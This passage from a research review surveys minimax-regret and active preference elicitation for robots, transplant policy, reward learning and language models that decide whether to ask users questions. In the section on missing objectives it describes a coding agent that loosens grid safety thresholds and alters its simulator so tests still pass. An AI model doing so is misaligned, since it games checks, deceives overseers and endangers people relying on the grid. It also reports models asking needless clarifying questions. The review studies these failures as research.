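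Suppose a robot has two routes across a factory. The short one is 10 metres long, with 4 of those metres through an area where people work. The long one is 16 metres long and avoids the area. If each metre in the work area counts as 1 + w metres, the short route counts as 10 + 4w metres and the long one as 16, so the short route is better whenever w is below 1.5. If w could be anything from 0 to 10, one comparison between the routes settles what the robot should do, and, as with the flats, the system doesn't need the exact value of w.

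Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, built a question rule on this idea. They measure regret as a ratio, the cost of a path under some set of weights divided by the cost of the best path under the same weights. At w = 0, the long route has a regret of 16/10 = 1.6. At w = 10, the short route has a regret of 50/16, or about 3.1. Their method has four steps:

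1. Draw many sets of weights at random and compute the best path for each.
2. For every pair of weight sets, add the regret of each one's best path under the other's weights. Multiply the sum by the probability, given the answers so far, of each of the two weight sets.
3. Show the person the two paths with the highest score, then update the probabilities on the assumption that the person answers correctly 85% of the time.
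4. After a fixed number of questions, average the weights according to their probabilities and follow the best path for that average.

Like the current-solution strategy, this method compares two options that could each be a serious mistake, but neither has to be the current recommendation. For the flats, with regret measured as a difference and all weights equally likely, it would select the question "A or C?", while the current-solution strategy selects "B or A?". The method uses regret only to choose questions. It doesn't recommend the path with the least maximum regret, and it offers no guarantee when it stops.

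Wilde and colleagues compared the regret method with a leading method that chose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. Simulated users, who erred more often when two paths were similar, answered 10 questions in each of 200 runs per task. In a driving task with four features, the information gain method estimated the weights more accurately, but both methods produced equally good driving. In a version with more features, the regret method brought the average path error close to zero by the eighth question, while the information gain method made little progress after the sixth.

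In the third task, a mobile robot crossed a building with 18 areas that a user might want it to use or avoid. The regret method found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while information gain still had an average error of about 15% after eight. Both methods learned the 19 weights poorly, which shows that finding a good path can require little knowledge of them.

Wilde and colleagues also measured how often simulated users would answer correctly and whether errors on one driving or navigation problem predicted errors on another.

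| Task | Correct answers, regret | Correct answers, information gain | Correlation with later path error: path error | Correlation with later path error: weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | 94% | 84% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Driving, more features | 96% | 92% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile robot | 99% | 99% | none | none |

The regret questions were easier because the two paths differed a lot in cost. The correlations suggest that a designer who wants to predict how the robot will drive in a new situation should test its driving, because the accuracy of its weights is a poor guide. The mobile robot is an exception because its weights belong to particular areas, and one journey gives no information about the areas it doesn't pass through. All of these users were simulated, and the researchers called for a study with people.

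Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that the regret rule requires a way to find the best behaviour for any given reward function, which can be slow or impossible for a complex agent. Their alternative lets the designer choose what matters, such as how a reward function ranks behaviours, and then asks the question expected to bring the still-plausible reward functions into closest agreement on it. In one simulation, the system learned where to hold a spoon for a patient by asking questions using one make of robot arm, and then had to apply the result to another make. Three versions of the method all learned rewards that transferred better than those learned by information gain.

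### Active reward learning in 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods choose questions based on uncertainty about the reward function, and usually stop when a budget runs out. Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system is trained to score highly on that model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, treats choosing comparisons as designing a sequence of experiments on a limited labelling budget. It also covers methods that choose which annotator to ask, as Lu and Boutilier's system chose which voter to ask.

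*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes information gain as the state of the art for small reward models and extends it to neural networks. A neural network has too many parameters to track the uncertainty in all of them, so the method tracks it along 200 directions. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the method predicted preferences at least as well as four established alternatives. Most of the answers were synthetic. When the answers came from a crowd of real annotators with differing preferences, none of the methods predicted them well.

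Language models need far more comparisons. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a 9-billion-parameter model write 16 responses to each prompt. They selected the two responses on which 100 variants of their reward model disagreed most about which a person would choose. A larger reward model, trained on human feedback, then compared the two. When the prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment, for example, "positive" and "Neutral" made a useful pair, but "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." did not. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a standard one that used 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the model as the comparisons arrived.

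*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes the closest current relative of the 2009 approach. One version of its method assumes accurate answers and keeps the set of all reward weights consistent with them, which corresponds to U. It makes up pairs of outcomes and looks for a pair that the remaining weights rank in different orders. It then adds the largest lead that each outcome could have over the other. In this report's terms, the sum is PMR(x, y) + PMR(y, x), where each term is a pairwise maximum regret. Wilde and colleagues add regrets in much the same way, but they compare only paths that are best under some set of weights. The made-up outcomes in the 2026 method may be impossible for any policy to achieve, so some of its questions may concern trade-offs the agent will never face.

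Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. A language model, not people, answered the comparisons, using a written description of the goals. In most cases, the learned reward function's ranking of behaviour was closer to the true ranking than that of a reward function a language model wrote directly from the same description. In one insulin task, the learned function's rank correlation with the true reward was 0.85, against 0.27 for the directly written one. In one traffic task, the learned function did worse, at −0.03 against 0.27.

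Other recent work also focuses on the uncertainty that matters to the decision. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) has clinicians compare patients' outcomes. It picks the question expected to reveal most about the share of patients for whom a treatment is preferable, because that share alone determines the best treatment policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares the behaviour of a trusted reference policy with that of the best policy under the current reward function. Under certain assumptions, including that both policies could still be optimal, it proves an upper limit on regret, meaning the total loss over the course of learning. This limit does not guarantee that the final policy is good.

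Researchers have also made the questions easier to answer. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, first work out which features a person neglected when demonstrating a task to a robot. They then choose questions by information gain, starting from a distribution that treats the weights of those features as unknown, and tell the person which features to look at. In simulations, this starting distribution raised the reward after five questions by 13% on average over the standard method. In a test with twelve people and ten questions per task, both the distribution and the explanations improved the learned reward. In simulations where the person had neglected only one feature, the gains from the explanations faded with more questions, because the answers did not show how to balance that feature against the others. *CRED* (2026) designs the surroundings of the task along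 with the two behaviours, and participants in its user study found the resulting questions easier.

The transplant study follows another of Regan and Boutilier's suggestions, to describe a policy by the number of important events it would produce. Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare the results of whole policies, such as life years gained per donor and deaths on the waiting list, so nobody had to assign a number to the reward for a single decision. They then trained a policy on the average of the learned weights. In a simulation based on US records from 2019, this policy achieved 95% of the utility of a planner that knew the future, compared with 66% for the policy in use.

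## What do these schemes suggest for asking humans about the objectives of AI systems?

The methods for choosing flats, cars and robot policies also suggest how an AI system could consult people about its objective. The system asks a question only if some answer could change what it does. It keeps asking until the worst loss its current plan could cause is tolerable, and then it acts. People don't have to write down a complete objective, which is hard to do even when choosing a rental car.

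Minimax regret always produces a recommendation, even when the regret is large. A flat-hunter can reject a poor recommendation, but a robot may simply carry it out. A designer must therefore also decide what the robot does while questions remain unanswered. One option is to forbid the robot from making any change the user has not yet permitted.

### Asking permission for side effects

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study a robot that knows its environment but not every side effect its user would object to. For example, a robot cleaning the floors may leave a door open and let the cat out. They divide the environment's features into those the robot may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. The robot leaves the uncertain features unchanged until the user permits a change.

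In their example, the robot must turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The direct route dirties a carpet. Other routes go through a closed door, and some of those also require moving a box that might hold something fragile. Suppose the routes have the lengths below, and that a long detour changes nothing the user might object to.

| Route | Permission needed | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 4 |
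| Through the door, moving box 1 | Door, box 1 | 6 |
| Through the door, moving box 2 | Door, box 2 | 7 |
| Through the door, around the boxes | Door | 9 |
| The long way round | None | 12 |

The robot first works out which features are worth asking about. It plans a route as if the user allowed everything, and that route crosses the carpet. It plans again with the carpet forbidden, and the new route opens the door and moves box 1. It keeps forbidding combinations of the features that earlier routes would change until no new feature appears. The building also has a third box and another closed door, but no route disturbs them, so the robot never asks about them. The four remaining features give 16 combinations to forbid, but the robot needs only five plans to cover them, because forbidding something that the best route leaves alone does not change the best route.

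The robot may then interrupt the user once, to ask about at most k features. Zhang and colleagues apply minimax regret to the choice of question, so the options are now questions instead of routes. Let V(q, c) be the value of the best route the robot can safely take after asking question q, if c is the set of changes the user would permit. The pairwise maximum regret of asking q instead of q′ is

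PMR(q, q′) = max over c of [V(q′, c) − V(q, c)]

In this example, a route's value is the negative of its number of steps. The adversary picks the permissions that make the robot's question perform worst relative to another question of the same size. The table shows three of the six possible questions about two features.

| Question | Worst case: the user would permit | Steps after this question | Steps after the best question | Maximum regret |
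|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Door and box 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Door and box 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Door and box 1 | Carpet | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door. It doesn't need to evaluate the other three questions because they all involve box 2, which isn't in any worst case in the table. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is always sufficient to consider the features that appear in worst cases. They also prove a second shortcut, which applies here because the worst case against "carpet and door" involves the door and box 1. A question can therefore have a lower maximum regret only if it covers box 1.

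They tested the algorithm in 1,500 simulated trials on a small grid with ten carpets, each of which the user might not want dirtied. It always found a question as good as the one exhaustive search found, and took much less time. A greedy method, adapted from Viappiani and Boutilier's way of building a set one option at a time, did well with questions about one or two features but fell behind as questions covered more features. The gap was largest for questions about four features out of ten relevant ones. When a question could cover nearly every uncertain feature, all the methods did well.

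Even if the robot approximates this search roughly, it stays safe because it changes only what the user has permitted. It may ask a less useful question, but regret here measures only the time the robot might have saved.

### When no safe plan exists yet

Without the long way round, the robot would have no safe route at the start and no baseline to improve. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) address this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their robot asks about one feature at a time and tries to use as few questions as possible to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

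Suppose a robot can take two routes, and both cross a rug. One also requires moving a box, and the other opening a door. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the user will allow it to cross the rug, and a 60% chance for each of the other two actions. Asking about the rug first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. Always asking about the likeliest permission that could still matter takes 2.24.

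Finding the best sequence of questions takes too much computation when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues give each feature a score. They call a set of features an irreducible infeasible set if forbidding all of them blocks every route, and permitting any one of them opens a route. Here, the rug forms one such set, and the box and the door together form another. The score is the sum of two products:

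- the chance of a "yes", multiplied by the share of blocking sets that the "yes" would remove
- the chance of a "no", multiplied by the share of routes that the "no" would close

The rug scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, while the box and the door each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the rug first. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, a robot choosing questions by this score or a more elaborate version asked nearly as few as with the best possible sequence. Computing that sequence took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets.

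This method needs a probability for each permission and minimizes the average number of questions rather than a worst-case loss, so it doesn't use minimax regret. Once the robot has a safe plan, it can switch to the 2018 method to look for a faster one.

If the robot proves that no safe plan exists, it stops and tells the user. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that this is too strict for mild side effects. A user may prefer a slightly dirty rug to a task that takes ten times as long or never gets done. Their method puts the task first and minimizes side effects within a set slack, the loss of task performance that the user will accept. Requiring the user's permission makes more sense when the damage would be permanent.

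### Asking about outcomes instead of decisions

The permission questions concern details that a user can easily picture, but the objectives of a large system are harder to ask about. Zilberstein and colleagues, in the transplant study, criticize surveys that ask which of two patients should have priority for an organ. People answering such questions have to judge the mechanism, although they care about what it achieves. Zilberstein and colleagues instead show participants the yearly results of two hypothetical allocation systems. In one comparison, the second system gives 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants choose a system or answer "too close to call".

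Their algorithm starts with up to 30 questions that cut the set of possible weights, as described earlier. If the weights are still too uncertain, it moves to a procedure called sieving:

1. Set up millions of hypothetical outcome profiles, scaled so that the person's favourite profile has the same proportions as their weights. Finding the favourite therefore reveals the weights.
2. Draw a small random sample and have the person sort it by comparing pairs.
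3. Remove every profile that cannot beat the best one in the sample under any weights consistent with the answers.
4. Repeat until few profiles remain, then find the best of them by direct comparison.

Step 3 removes a profile when the pairwise maximum regret of keeping the favourite instead is zero or less. On average, each round of sieving removes at least half of the profiles, so the method can guarantee a bound on the expected number of questions.

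The 26 participants came from academic communities. Average life years gained per donor received the largest average weight, 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list at 0.28. The distance that hearts travel received only 0.04. Each participant then answered ten more random questions, and the learned weights correctly predicted 75.8% of these answers. Most of the wrong predictions were for pairs of options that differed by at most 0.1 in utility, and counting these as correct raises the figure to 91.2%. Three language models that read the participants' answers and written explanations predicted no better than the weights did.

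A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life reached 92% of the best achievable utility, compared with 95% for the trained policy and 66% for current practice. Most of the improvement over current practice therefore came from pursuing life years, and the elicited balance among the other goals added the last three percentage points. That balance mattered to some patients from disadvantaged communities, whose transplant rate was 66.2% under the trained policy and 60.8% under the simple rule.

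These scores measure how well each policy serves the estimated average weights, so they can't show whether the estimates are right or whether the views of 26 academics represent those of patients and surgeons. Participants also disagreed a lot. The weight on waiting-list survival had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The study is good evidence that people can compare the outcomes of a complex system, but weaker evidence for minimax regret, because the researchers did not use it to choose the participants' questions.

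### The true objective may not be on the list

A regret guarantee covers only the utility functions in U. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective counts power cuts and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

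If the designer had used an elicitation scheme to ask how to trade off power cuts against test results, the answers could have brought minimax regret to zero. Yet no weight on those two features would have exposed the danger, because the safety margin was not one of them. A single wrong answer can also exclude the person's real utility function, but this failure could occur even if every answer were truthful. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly criticize the permission methods for assuming that the robot already knows which side effects are possible, since a robot whose model omits the rug will never ask about it.

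Designers can add a feature once they notice it is missing, and the permission rule offers some protection for any feature the system can detect. For features nobody has listed, other researchers let the system ask for help without a list of objectives. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can make mistakes it can't undo. When a situation is unlike any the agent has seen, it asks a human mentor, who shows it what to do.

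They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor goes to zero over time, and so does the rate at which it asks. They call this shortfall regret, but it is an average rather than a worst-case loss. The proof requires that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. The bound on the average shortfall can also shrink slowly. If six numbers describe each situation, halving the bound takes about 16,000 times as many steps.

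*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also relies on mentors. Its agent starts from a very broad prior over possible environments and hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimizing look risky. The paper proves that the optimizing part of the agent does not cause any simply describable event until a mentor has caused it. The method is not yet practical, because the paper leaves finding a version that a computer can run to future work. Mentors reduce the need for a complete list of objectives, but they have to know what to do, which is hard when the system is more capable than they are.

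### A capable system keeps gaining options

A regret certificate can lapse when a new option appears, and a system that is getting more capable finds new options all the time. Marklund and colleagues argue that this makes any fixed objective dangerous if it rewards outcomes. They prove a lower bound on the information about the designer's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ D / p

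Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. D is a measure of the gap between two levels of performance. One is the lowest safe value, v. The other, b, is roughly the value the agent would produce by optimizing an objective unrelated to the real one:

D = v · log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

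If v is 0.5 and b is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, which takes at least 2.3 million yes-or-no answers. The number is large because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, and so must identify safe ones for every possibility.

The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous. A weighted sum instead assumes that a few numbers determine the value of everything, which is why 40 questions were enough in the transplant study. Real preferences probably lie in between, and we can't tell from either model how many questions they would take.

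The theorem also assumes that the designer sets the objective without knowing what the agent will be able to do. An agent that asks after discovering its options breaks that assumption, because it needs answers only about outcomes it can now reach. Marklund and colleagues suggest two possible remedies. The agent can continue learning preferences, or the designer can limit how hard it optimizes, which also limits how useful it can be.

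Minimax regret fits the first remedy well if the agent recomputes its regret and asks again before it uses a new option. Someone must then be available to answer for as long as the agent's abilities grow. The agent must also recognize which new options differ in ways that matter, which raises the problem of missing features again.

### People may misjudge what they are asked about

Participants in the transplant study could compare deaths with life years because both are familiar and countable. An AI system may ask about outcomes that nobody has experienced, or whose main effects appear decades later. A person can still choose between two such outcomes, and the system would treat the choice as firm evidence.

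The wording can also change the answer. The transplant interface describes the same result both as a rise in waiting-list survival from 53.5% to 67.4% and as 692 fewer deaths a year. A person might choose differently depending on which description they saw, and then no single utility function would fit both answers. A system that always used the same wording would not detect this, and its reported regret could still be close to zero.

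A designer can check for such effects by repeating some comparisons in different words and adding random validation questions, as Zilberstein and colleagues did. These checks make the interview longer, and most question-selection rules would never choose them, because the expected answers would not change the recommendation.

### Training with rater comparisons and written principles

Developers of large AI models usually don't maintain a set of possible reward functions. Marklund and colleagues note that developers can learn rewards from people's comparisons or derive them from a constitution, a written list of principles. Either method produces one objective, with no record of the others that would have fitted the evidence equally well. Without a set of possible reward functions, there is no adversary or witness, so maximum regret can't be computed.

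A designer could approximate maximum regret by taking the largest loss under any of many variants of a reward model, such as the 100 that Asghari and colleagues used to choose comparisons. Disagreement among the variants would be a useful warning. But all the variants learn from the same raters and can share their mistakes, so the true regret could be large even when the variants agree.

Written principles are harder to fit into the scheme. "Be honest" and "be helpful" allow a very wide range of trade-offs between honesty and helpfulness. Questions about specific conflicts could narrow that range, much as the transplant comparisons narrowed the possible weights on six goals.

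"Regret" also has another meaning in model training. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) scores a model's behaviour by how far it falls short of the best behaviour in the same context, and trains the model to reduce that shortfall. The method interprets comparisons people have already made and doesn't choose which ones to ask for.

### Language models that decide whether to ask

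Language models now face the same decision in ordinary use, when a request is ambiguous and they must choose whether to act or ask. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest match to the zero-regret rule. Under its test, a model should act if some action is acceptable under every preference the person might have. It should ask if each possible preference has an acceptable action but no single action suits them all. If the person's requirements can't all be met, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

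When only the best options are acceptable, an action suits every possible preference exactly when its maximum regret is zero. For example, if the weight on quiet lies between 1/4 and 5/8, a model should recommend flat B without asking another question.

Li and colleagues gave models 4,320 problems about sharing out objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. The right response was to act in half of them. GPT-6-Astra chose the wrong kind of response, or gave one that the scoring program couldn't read, in 14% of the problems where it should have acted and under 1% of those where it should have asked or proposed a change. For Claude-5-Sonnet, these error rates were about 22% and 4%. Both models were therefore good at noticing missing information, but they more often failed to recognize when it didn't matter.

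Clearer instructions about the form of the answer removed many of these errors. In a separate set of 540 matched pairs, GPT-6-Astra got both problems right in 77% of pairs under the original instructions and 98% under the clearer ones. The needless questions may therefore be due to the instructions as much as to the models' reasoning.

Most other recent methods use averages. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a method called REVOIR, which has a language model do the following:

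1. List a few things the user might mean and weight each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. Estimate the expected reward of the best action available now.
3. Simulate the user's answers to several possible questions, and estimate the expected reward of acting after each answer, minus the cost of asking.
4. Ask the best question if its value is higher than that of acting, and otherwise act.

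In simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer, and relied on their corrections instead. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, tended to ask fewer questions when given more reasoning effort, even where questions would have helped. Language models simulated the users in these tests. REVOIR is also myopic, like the scores described earlier.

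*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weighs the expected gain from a question against the user's effort in the same way, in settings from casual games to medical diagnosis. *CLAIM* (2026) instead picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the answer, which can favour informative questions that are irrelevant to the decision. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4-mini where the assistant's answer was final, methods based on uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for similar accuracy.

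Some of this work uses the word "regret" but not the minimax criterion. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to explain when people ask for clarification. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's whole conversation against that of a reference planner and defines regret as the average shortfall. The score penalizes models that keep asking after the user's meaning is clear. K2-Think V2 identified the right meaning in 74% of conversations but took about four turns, while GPT 4.1 identified it in 79% and took 1.2 turns. When simulated users contradicted themselves, Qwen 3.5 Flash took more than twice as many turns, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%.

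Only Li and colleagues' test has a direct counterpart in minimax regret elicitation, which Li and colleagues cite, and the test covers only the case of zero regret. None of these methods chooses questions by minimax regret. The difference matters most when a mistake is unlikely but severe. Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear out some old files. The assistant thinks there is a 99.5% chance that the user wants them all gone, and a 0.5% chance that some are irreplaceable.

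| Action | All can go (99.5%) | Some are irreplaceable (0.5%) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 2 | −100 | 100 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Deleting the files has an expected value of 1.49, and asking first would raise this by 0.5 to 1.99. If a question takes 1 point from the user, a system that uses expected value deletes the files without asking. A system that uses minimax regret would leave the files alone, with a maximum regret of 2. If it tolerates a regret of at most 1, the number of points a question takes, it asks.

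The same caution would make the assistant useless if the adversary could choose any meaning of a request. Almost any action would be disastrous under some far-fetched meaning, so regret would stay high and the assistant would never stop asking questions. Someone must therefore decide which meanings are plausible enough to include, just as a designer who uses expected value must decide how likely each meaning is.
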